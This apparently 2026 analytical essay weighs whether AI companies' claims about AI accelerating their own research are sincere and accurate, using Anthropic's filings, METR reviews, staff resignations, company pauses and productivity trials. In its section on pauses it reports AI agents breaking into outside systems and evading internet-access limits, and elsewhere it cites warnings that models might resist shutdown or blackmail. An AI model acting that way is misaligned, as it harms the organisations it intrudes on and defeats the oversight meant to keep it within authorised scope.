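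In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen and defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Like OpenAI's definition, this one covers AI-assisted research, so the claim could be true even if people still made every important decision.

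Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The model's safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), is much calmer in tone. Anthropic wrote that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers" and that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

The safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released on 7 October, gave a higher figure, about 1.7 times according to Mowshowitz. A safety document was an odd place to put the number if the company wanted to excite customers or investors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) presents the model as a cheap, fast tool for routine work. It has headings on performance, pricing, safety and availability but none on self-improvement.

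Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October. In an amended version in November, it told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

| Document | Main readers | Claim | What the claim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | The industry, governments and the public | Self-improvement is starting to happen | AI's growing role in building AI, without a figure |
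| Anthropic's safety document for Opus 5.5, 22 September | Safety specialists and customers | No sustained doubling caused by AI | The part of the acceleration that AI caused |
| Safety document for Haiku 5.5, 7 October, as Mowshowitz reports it | Safety specialists and customers | About 1.7 times | Apparently faster growth in test scores, from any cause |
| Prospectus as amended in November | Investors | The threshold may be close | Distance from the threshold, not a speed-up |

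On a quick reading, these claims seem to get stronger as the audience changes from safety specialists to investors. In September Anthropic said it was "far from" replacing its researchers, and by November it said it was near its threshold.

### Whether the figures contradict each other

In November, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz writes that adding more of Anthropic's recent models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so the figure of 1.7 and METR's figure appear to use the same measure.

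Faster growth in test scores has several possible causes, including better data, new research ideas that people had without help, and AI. To compare it with the claim in the Opus 5.5 document, you need only the part that AI caused. Let T be the total acceleration and s the share of the increase that AI caused. A simple estimate of the acceleration due to AI is then

1 + s × (T − 1)

METR thought that AI probably caused most of the increase. If AI caused 60% of it, a total of 1.9 implies an AI contribution of 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.54, and a total of 1.7 implies 1.42. Even if AI caused all of it, neither figure would reach 2. Anthropic could therefore report a total of 1.7 in October without contradicting its September statement that AI had not caused a sustained doubling. The September document also put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which is compatible with these figures.

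The prospectus is also consistent with this. A company whose AI-driven acceleration is 1.5 and rising is below a threshold of 2 but may reach it soon. In July Anthropic had named both replacing researchers and greatly accelerating research as relevant to the threshold, so it could be close to the threshold through acceleration even if it was far from replacing any researchers.

Anthropic did change which part of the truth it emphasized. It told readers who might demand safeguards "not yet", which was reassuring, and told investors "perhaps soon", which could attract or warn them. That resembles strategic amplification, but the timing may also explain it. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models in METR's analysis finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Someone who honestly updated the estimate after each model could have made bolder claims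 over the same weeks. The Haiku figure also rose in a safety document, where a higher number was against Anthropic's interest.

The uncertainty still lets a company choose which estimate to present. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic was actually progressing at 1.3 times its old rate, or at 3 times. An executive could stress the low end to a safety reviewer and the high end to an investor, and METR's data would not clearly refute either. Better measurements would limit this choice more than heavier penalties would, since no court can punish someone for choosing an estimate that the evidence allows.

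Whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold depends on the same uncertainty. For the AI-driven part to reach 2, the total must be at least 1 + 1/s, where s is the share of the increase caused by AI. If that share is 80%, the total must be at least 2.25, which is well inside METR's confidence interval. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its report and Anthropic's policy and wrote, in a post Mowshowitz quotes, that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic's measure might have been lower than hers, or the company might have been waiting to see whether the acceleration was "sustained", a word that gives it some discretion over timing.

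### Other differences between the essay and the prospectus

In his essay, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni saw later that month, Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It also said that new models drive its revenue.

These positions don't strictly contradict each other. Mowshowitz concluded from the final filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The company had attached a similar condition in June. But someone who read only the essay would probably expect more restraint than someone who read only the prospectus.

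Anthropic said publicly in September that safety work took up about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure was missing from the draft prospectus. Wang and Soni found no disclosure of safety research spending in the draft, where the company described the returns on such spending as unclear. Anthropic may have left the figure out because it thought investors would dislike it. But a careful lawyer might also have cut it just because one week of data is weak support for a statement that investors can sue over.

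The draft and the published filing contained consistent warnings about the dangers of AI, including that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to something like blackmail. Anthropic wrote the draft for the SEC to review before the public saw it, so the comparison is a weak test of candour, but the company did not remove these warnings when it began selling the shares.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

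To establish which document is closest to the truth, someone has to check the documents against the underlying evidence, as METR did with two of Anthropic's risk reports. Comparing the documents with each other can't establish this.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR reviewed the report in May and found its support for this conclusion inadequate. METR wrote that, based on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". This mistake probably made the results look slightly more reassuring, because "no" seems to have meant that the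 model couldn't do the work.

Anthropic helped METR a good deal in finding these faults. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Ordinary readers had little chance of finding the same faults, because Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

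A subtler difference appeared in September. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access, and examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. METR stated that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the summary of its safety document, Anthropic wrote that external testing had produced findings "consistent with" its judgement that the model fell short of the threshold. That may be true, but a reader could easily take METR's test as stronger support than METR intended. Anthropic was also able to review and edit METR's account before METR approved the final text.

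In November METR criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August, concluding that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as ETV Bharat reports. METR had read the public report, a private version of it and other internal data. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and a company that exaggerated its progress at every opportunity would not have understated it.

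The understatement could have come from a company that tells each audience what suits it, since a low figure in a risk report helps the company avoid the duties that come with the threshold, or from an honest company that was slow to notice a change. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and at least one of the models that later led to a higher estimate had not finished training by the start of August.

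Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company that always exaggerates would understate its progress in such a report 5% of the time, an honest company 30% of the time, and a company that tailors its claims to each audience 60% of the time. If the three were equally likely beforehand, finding an understatement would change their probabilities to about 5%, 32% and 63%. This nearly rules out constant exaggeration, but it makes tailored claims only twice as likely as honest error.

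Secrecy could also explain the understatement. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the company's cuts to METR's November report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The same concerns might have made the August report vaguer than the company's private view.

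The private version of the August report could help settle this. If it gave a higher estimate than the public version for the same quantity, Anthropic knowingly gave the public a lower estimate than it believed, though perhaps to protect secrets. If both versions gave the same low estimate, the error was probably in the evidence or in what the company believed.

### Critics rarely face the same penalties

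Critics who call self-improvement a fantasy don't have to sign a prospectus, so outsiders have fewer chances to see whether they would make the same claim if they could be penalized for being wrong. A bet is another way to test this. After Anthropic's financial projections became public, Gary Marcus said he didn't think there was "a chance in hell" that the company would meet them. Mowshowitz replied that he would consider betting against anyone who offered odds that matched such confidence. If Marcus refused every such bet, he might be less certain than he sounded, but he might also dislike gambling, as many people do, or reasonably suspect that the other side knew more.

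Mowshowitz also quotes a forecaster named Charles, who did bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would not grow tenfold during 2026. Charles had expected to lose, but raised his chance of winning to about 30% after seeing the company's slower third quarter. His statement is more informative than a flat prediction because he gave a probability and had already put money on the outcome.

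## Whether insiders act on their beliefs at a cost to themselves

Someone who bets on a forecast loses money if it is wrong. AI company staff rarely bet in public, but some have given up jobs or risked their shares because of what they say they believe. Their employers have also paused training and held back models. Such acts can be costly signals, meaning actions that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief.

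### What makes a cost informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained that a degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees much harder to get. If everyone found them equally hard to get, employers would learn nothing from a degree, however expensive it was.

Two hypothetical researchers would each lose $1 million in shares by resigning in protest. The first thinks the company is endangering the world and would pay $3 million to stop contributing and speak freely. The second has no such fear but values the fame she would gain at $300,000. Only the first resigns, so outsiders can infer what he believes. If fame and job offers were worth $1.2 million to the second, both would resign, and outsiders couldn't tell from the resignations what either of them believed.

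A sacrifice may also show that someone believes AI is dangerous without showing that they expect recursive self-improvement. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous because today's agents break into computers has a reason to leave an AI company, even if they expect people to run AI research for another thirty years. Insiders who expect recursive self-improvement next year and look forward to it have a reason to stay and keep their shares.

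### What mortgage managers did with their own homes

After the American housing market crashed in 2007, many people assumed that Wall Street had known how bad its mortgages were. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at how people in the mortgage business had bought and sold their own homes. Managers might praise the housing market at work because their bonuses depended on it, but they had no such incentive to buy a second home at the top of the market.

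Cheng and his co-authors picked 400 managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who traded and priced securities made from bundles of mortgages. The researchers used public records to trace the homes each manager owned, bought or sold from 2000 to 2010.

They did the same for two groups of 400 people with no special knowledge of housing. One group was stock analysts, who worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom. The other was lawyers who did not practise real estate law and who matched the managers in age and location. Without these groups, a manager's second home would be hard to interpret, because rich people buy second homes in most years.

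Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold property in 2004–2006. Since it is hard to guess when a crash will start, they should at least have avoided buying more. They did neither. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners, with the yearly rates for 2004, 2005 and 2006 added together:

| | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 29.1 | 21.6 | 19.8 |
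| Sold a home without replacing it | 9.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |

The gap in purchases between managers and analysts was clearest in 2005, when it was about 7 per 100 homeowners after adjusting for age and for owning several homes. Most of the other yearly gaps could be due to chance. But relative to the analysts, the managers also bought more aggressively in Southern California than in New York, where the bubble was smaller. By the end of 2010, the managers had lost more on their trades than the analysts had. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than managers who invested in those securities, even though critics most suspected the sellers of knowing the truth.

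These results suggest that the managers sincerely believed in the market. Cheng said in the Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew* that people should ask whether bankers "got caught up in the hype of the bubble".

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy". It showed a mansion owned by the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund that had bet against mortgage securities. People buy houses to live in as well as to make money, and the managers' average income had risen by 37% since the years before the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues had considered this, and reasoned that managers who knew their bonuses would soon stop should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. They found little sign of this. Many of the managers who lost their jobs in the crash had to sell their homes.

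The study still can't rule out that some managers had bet against housing in other ways. It also can't show whether the managers' beliefs were biased or the evidence was misleading because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble.

In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' confidence by a different private decision, when to exercise their stock options. These options let executives buy company shares at a fixed price. When the market price is far above that price, most executives should take the profit fairly early, because their pay and reputation already depend on the same company. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they repeatedly held on to such options, which kept their own money at risk. On average,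 these executives earned no more by waiting than they would have from a stock market index, so they apparently didn't know anything that the market had missed.

### People who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the value of his shares at about $2 million. In an online discussion that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo estimated that they made up about 85% of his family's wealth. If both figures are right, the family would have had about $350,000 without the shares.

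Kokotajlo may not have lost the shares. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. But Kokotajlo couldn't count on that when he refused to sign, and the strength of his refusal as a signal depends on what he expected to lose.

Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he distrusted the company, but only indirect evidence of when he expected self-improving AI. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which it arrives by 2027, so he may well have both distrusted OpenAI and expected self-improving AI soon.

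Like OpenAI's other whistleblowers, he offered little new evidence about the models. That June, he helped organise an open letter from AI company staff. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that his only specific complaint in the accompanying news article was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer added that confidentiality agreements may have prevented the staff from saying more.

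Sharon Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. Individual temperament is a less plausible explanation for so many departures than for one. But some of these people could find similar work at a competitor, so they would give up much less by leaving.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had more to do with self-improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that concerns about recursive self-improvement motivated him and that he expected "superhuman systems" soon. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he was 27 and left the AI industry altogether, so he gave up his career in AI as well as his job at Anthropic.

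Coxon left Anthropic after four months, though employees had to stay for six to keep their shares. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) didn't give the value of his shares. Someone who cared mainly about money would probably have waited two more months. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably kept their shares.

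He also got attention in return, which can be valuable. His announcement had over 115 million views within about a day. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares would gain value if his warning convinced investors that AI was about to become extremely powerful, and might lose value if it led to strict regulation.

Coxon's testimony about his colleagues may be more useful than his own sacrifice. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He had heard what they said in private, and he no longer had Anthropic shares to protect. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. Someone who only wanted to damage the company would have left that out.

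Some resignations have little to do with RSI. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026).

### People who stayed, sold or gave shares away

Most staff stay, and leaving would cost many of them a lot of money. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). But staying is weak evidence against a belief in danger. Someone who didn't believe in the danger would stay for the money, and a researcher as worried as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger might also stay because he thinks he can reduce it.

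Share sales could be more revealing. In December 2024, Fortune's *OpenAI* news page reported that hundreds of current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million of shares. Even employees who expect OpenAI to build an AI that would automate all research have good reasons to sell, though selling might look like doubt.

Say an engineer has $10 million in shares and almost nothing else. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they will become five times as valuable and a 40% chance that they will become worthless, so on average she expects their value to triple. If she keeps them all, she also has a 40% chance of losing nearly everything. The Kelly criterion, a common rule for making a fortune grow without risking ruin, would have her keep this fraction of her wealth in shares:

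p − (1 − p)/b

Here p is the chance of success and b is the profit on each dollar if the company succeeds. For her, the fraction is 0.6 − 0.4/4 = 0.5, so she should sell half. If she put the chance at 30%, she should sell seven-eighths. The share she sells depends on her beliefs, but an outsider would need to know her other savings and her attitude to risk to infer those beliefs from it.

Greg Brockman has kept a stake in OpenAI that he agreed in court was worth close to $30 billion, The American Bazaar reported. Keeping it is consistent with great confidence in the company, but the president of a private company can't sell a large stake without alarming other investors. Altman has no shares in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000, according to Fore, so he can't be using hype to raise the value of his own shares. He could still want to raise money for the company or gain influence.

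Giving shares away is even weaker evidence of when a founder expects RSI to arrive. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. This is a large sacrifice, but a founder could make that pledge whether they expected RSI in 2028 or in 2080.

Anthropic is now a listed company, so US law requires its directors and top executives to report their trades publicly. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported in July that the company was considering how employees might sell their shares. If executives sold much faster than usual while predicting rapid self-improvement, that could be some evidence that they doubt the prediction. Sales scheduled long before would have to be excluded.

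### Pauses and shelved models

OpenAI gave up development time and sales in 2026. In July its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The company then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

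OpenAI could keep selling its older models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the release it had cancelled. Competing companies bring out new models every month or so, so the delay had a real but limited cost.

The pauses also have simpler explanations than a fear of superintelligence. A company whose product has just broken into another company's systems will want to fix it, whatever it expects from AI in 2028. OpenAI had legal reasons for caution too. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the attack, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, and customers might sue if a model exceeded its instructions and harmed them. The pauses are moderate evidence that OpenAI takes present dangers seriously, but almost no evidence about its beliefs on RSI, because a company that thought RSI was fifty years away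 would have had the same reasons to pause.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests.

Anthropic has promised to wait two weeks before using a new model to build its successors. If each new model made research 10% faster than the last, the company would lose about 1.4 days of work during a 14-day wait. But a company that privately thought its models were useless for research would expect to lose nothing by waiting. The promise is therefore easiest to make for companies that don't believe in RSI, which is the opposite of what a costly signal requires. The length of the wait may be more informative. Amodei had proposed 60 to 90 days, which on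 the same assumption would lose the company six to nine days of work per model. If Anthropic chose two weeks because a longer wait would have slowed its research too much, it must have thought its models were useful for research.

Spending on computing power has a similar weakness as evidence. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about two-fifths of its revenue on infrastructure and computing. This suggests that it thinks its product is valuable, but much of that computing is used to answer customers' requests, which could be profitable even if people always had to direct AI research. Amazon and Microsoft also buy huge numbers of chips, partly to rent to other companies, which could be profitable without RSI.

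### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic has sometimes weakened a commitment when keeping it would have been expensive. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before releasing a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released such a model without fully meeting the original promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and had a defined process for such changes. Obsolete pointed out that breaking the policy carried no penalty except possible damage to the company's reputation.

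The change in February 2026 was more important. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to Daily Sabah, the new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do alone.

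Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic kept its promise until doing so might have hurt the company. The change is evidence that the company would not accept a large loss because of the dangers it describes. But it is not evidence against a belief in RSI, because a company that expected the first self-improving AI to give its owner a decisive advantage would be especially reluctant to stop while its rivals continued.

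The calls for a slowdown in June 2026 had a similar condition. Anthropic's was that no competitor should take advantage of a pause, which Daily Sabah wrote was widely regarded as nearly impossible to meet soon. If a pause would cost a company $20 billion and had a 1% chance of happening, the expected cost of offering to join would be $200 million. The company might gain more than that in goodwill, so even an insincere company could make the offer.

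A sincere company might make the same offer, though. A company that thinks a one-sided pause would only hand the lead to a less careful rival can honestly want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Outsiders could learn more from what a company spends on making a joint pause possible, for instance on ways to verify that rivals have stopped. OpenAI has asked since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI's abilities, so the idea is older than its plans to sell shares, but a company gives up very little by asking for one.

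Anthropic listed on the stock market in November despite its warnings. The company can use the money for safety research, but it now has shareholders who may object to a costly pause. OpenAI postponed its listing, and Altman cited safety. That may be true, but in the weeks around the announcement OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, which would have been awkward to explain in a prospectus.

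### Choices that depend on when RSI arrives

A study of AI staff modelled on Cheng and colleagues' work would need to look at decisions that make sense only if RSI is near. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 has less reason to save for retirement in 2060, whether they expect disaster or enormous wealth for everyone. They might also turn down a long training course or prefer a smaller payment now to a larger one in ten years. Researchers could compare these choices with those of equally well-paid engineers at other technology companies. If AI staff saved as much as those engineers, their forecasts would look less sincere, though many people fail to act on things they firmly believe. No such study appears to exist.

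Sceptics also sometimes take career risks for their beliefs. Yann LeCun, who regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, left a senior job at Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that takes a different approach. He may have had other reasons to leave, since Meta had recently put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work, and his new company gives him a financial interest in being right. But if he had secretly expected language models to succeed, he would have been unlikely to risk the next stage of his career on an alternative.

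Giving something up for a belief can show that a person is sincere, but not that the belief is right. Coxon gave up his shares and his career partly because he expected superhuman AI soon. LeCun gave up his job to do work based on the assumption that the technology behind today's models won't lead to superhuman AI. Both are probably sincere, but at least one of them is likely to be wrong. Similarly, the mortgage managers put their own money into the housing market just before it crashed.

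## Whether insiders measure their own speed-up correctly

The direct way to check insiders' beliefs about their own speed-up is to time similar work with and without AI, then compare the result with what the workers believed.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed jobs the projects needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to allow AI for each job, so the programmers couldn't save the easy jobs for AI. They completed 246 jobs of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5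 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available in early 2025.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the jobs when they could use AI.

The programmers took 19% longer with AI, a speed-up of 1/1.19, or 0.84, but estimated that it saved them 20% of their time, a speed-up of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Together, error in the evidence and belief bias had therefore inflated their figure by a factor of about 1.5. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the programmers overestimated how much AI helped them than that AI slowed them down by much.

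The programmers seem to have sincerely believed that AI sped them up. METR paid them $150 an hour whether or not AI helped, and they had no AI product to promote. They also recorded the hours that contradicted their belief. Their predictions for each job had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time it took, both with AI and without it, so they could tell long jobs from short ones even though they mistook a slowdown from AI for a speed-up.

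Experts who only read a description of the trial made worse predictions. Becker and colleagues offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast of the result. On average, the economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, but most of the economists were academics, so shares in an AI company can't be the main reason for the economists' mistake.

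Screen recordings suggest how the programmers could have misjudged their speed. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and it is easy to mistake less effort for less time, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

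These programmers had unusually little to gain from AI because their projects were old and complicated and they already knew them well. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have much more practice with AI and much better models. The trial shows that skilled people can sincerely misjudge even whether AI makes them faster or slower, but it doesn't show that AI companies' staff are wrong by the same amount.

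### What newer tools changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speed-ups of about 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include no effect.

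METR thinks even these figures are unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Other programmers ran several AI agents at once and could no longer say how long each task had taken.

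METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed up programmers materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. A sceptic who cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI is therefore using an outdated result. The finding about self-deception has held up better, since METR still warns that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

A cheaper method is to study the records AI tools leave behind. METR (2026) took 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had actually spent. But the time without AI is a language model's guess, and the records cover only tasks that staff chose to give to Claude Code, so a 13-fold saving on those tasks does not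 mean that a person's total output rose 13-fold.

In METR's May survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The estimate for 2025 is close to the 1.25-fold speed-up that programmers in that trial believed they had, and well above the 0.84 that METR measured. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Still, a year of hindsight does not seem to have made the estimates more modest.

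### What the companies counted

AI companies have published many figures about their own work, but none comes from a trial like METR's.

| Figure | What it counts | Who judged | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Code that Anthropic accepted into its main collection | Anthropic, from its records | Whether the code was worth writing, and the time people spent directing and checking it |
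| The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Lines of code | Anthropic, from its records | Longer code for the same result, and all work other than coding |
| Anthropic's research staff produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview | Output with AI against imagined output without it | The staff themselves (median of 130) | Any timed comparison |
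| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in August 2026 | Tasks where Claude took the leading part under human supervision | Anthropic | How much sooner the tasks were finished |
| OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026 | Tasks that agents finished alone | OpenAI, by its own estimate | What people spent on checking, and on the other 54% |

The share of code that AI writes depends heavily on what counts as code. Amodei said that his prediction that AI would write 90% of code had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the average share at more like 50% for merged code, excluding throwaway scripts.

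Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really does write 90% of the code, engineers are probably less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. One reader objected that engineers are responsible for the code they merge, so the guess could be right only if code quality had collapsed. But code can work well and still do something that nobody would have paid an engineer to do.

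The eightfold figure has a similar weakness. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was expected to take, but they took longer to finish. Anyone who judged them by lines of code would have concluded that AI had made them faster.

Staff polls cover more than coding, but they ask people to imagine working without AI, which gets harder the more they use it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions an Anthropic engineer who hadn't written a line of code in five months. That engineer can accurately report what Claude did last week but can only guess how long the same work would take by hand.

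It is also unclear what people mean when they say they produce four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one literal reading, in which Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if every technical employee instead did four hours' work in each hour. The full title adds that the author would then expect powerful AI radically sooner. Staff may have meant something weaker, such as finishing four times as many tasks, including some they would previously have skipped.

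Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads comes closest to measuring a change in who does the research. But Anthropic itself decides where helping ends and leading begins. If the index gives every task equal weight, Claude's share of the tasks could also differ greatly from its share of the work. Suppose Claude led 26 tasks that would take a person two hours each, while people led 74 that took 20 hours each. Claude would have led 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work. And since people supervised all the research, the index provides little evidence about whether Claude could do research alone.

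OpenAI asked its staff a more revealing question, about what they would give up to keep the company's most advanced coding agents for three months. According to OpenAI, the median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports 101 respondents. If six people with the agents get as much done as ten without them, each person is 10/6, or about 1.7, times as productive with the agents. That is much less than 4, although it comes from a different company and model.

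Researchers answering this question may be reluctant to give up colleagues they like, which would make the agents look less valuable, and the choice was hypothetical. Losing four people out of ten may also reduce a team's output by less than 40%, in which case 1.7 is too high. But asking about a specific sacrifice leaves less room for vagueness than asking about productivity, and here it produced a lower estimate.

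### What eight times as much code could imply

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to produce eight times as much code. He gave the result as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that they divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. If each line of code is as useful as before, a standard economic model gives

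speed-up = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The speed-up is much smaller than 8 because each extra line of code adds less as code becomes plentiful and ideas and experiments don't.

Kwa found that the 2.8 figure barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. It depends heavily on the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, which he didn't know and assumed was half. The formula gives 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

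AI also tends to write more code than a person would for the same job. From data on ten programmers in METR's first trial, Kwa estimated that their code was 1.83 times as long with AI, though the true figure could be from about 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the researchers' speed-up is then only about 1.8 to 2.1.

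Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in spring 2026. Kwa doubted that longer code could explain most of this increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025 and he had heard that the later models weren't much wordier than the earlier ones. He was less sure how much of the code was barely useful, or written because working with AI is fun. His best guess was that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as fast.

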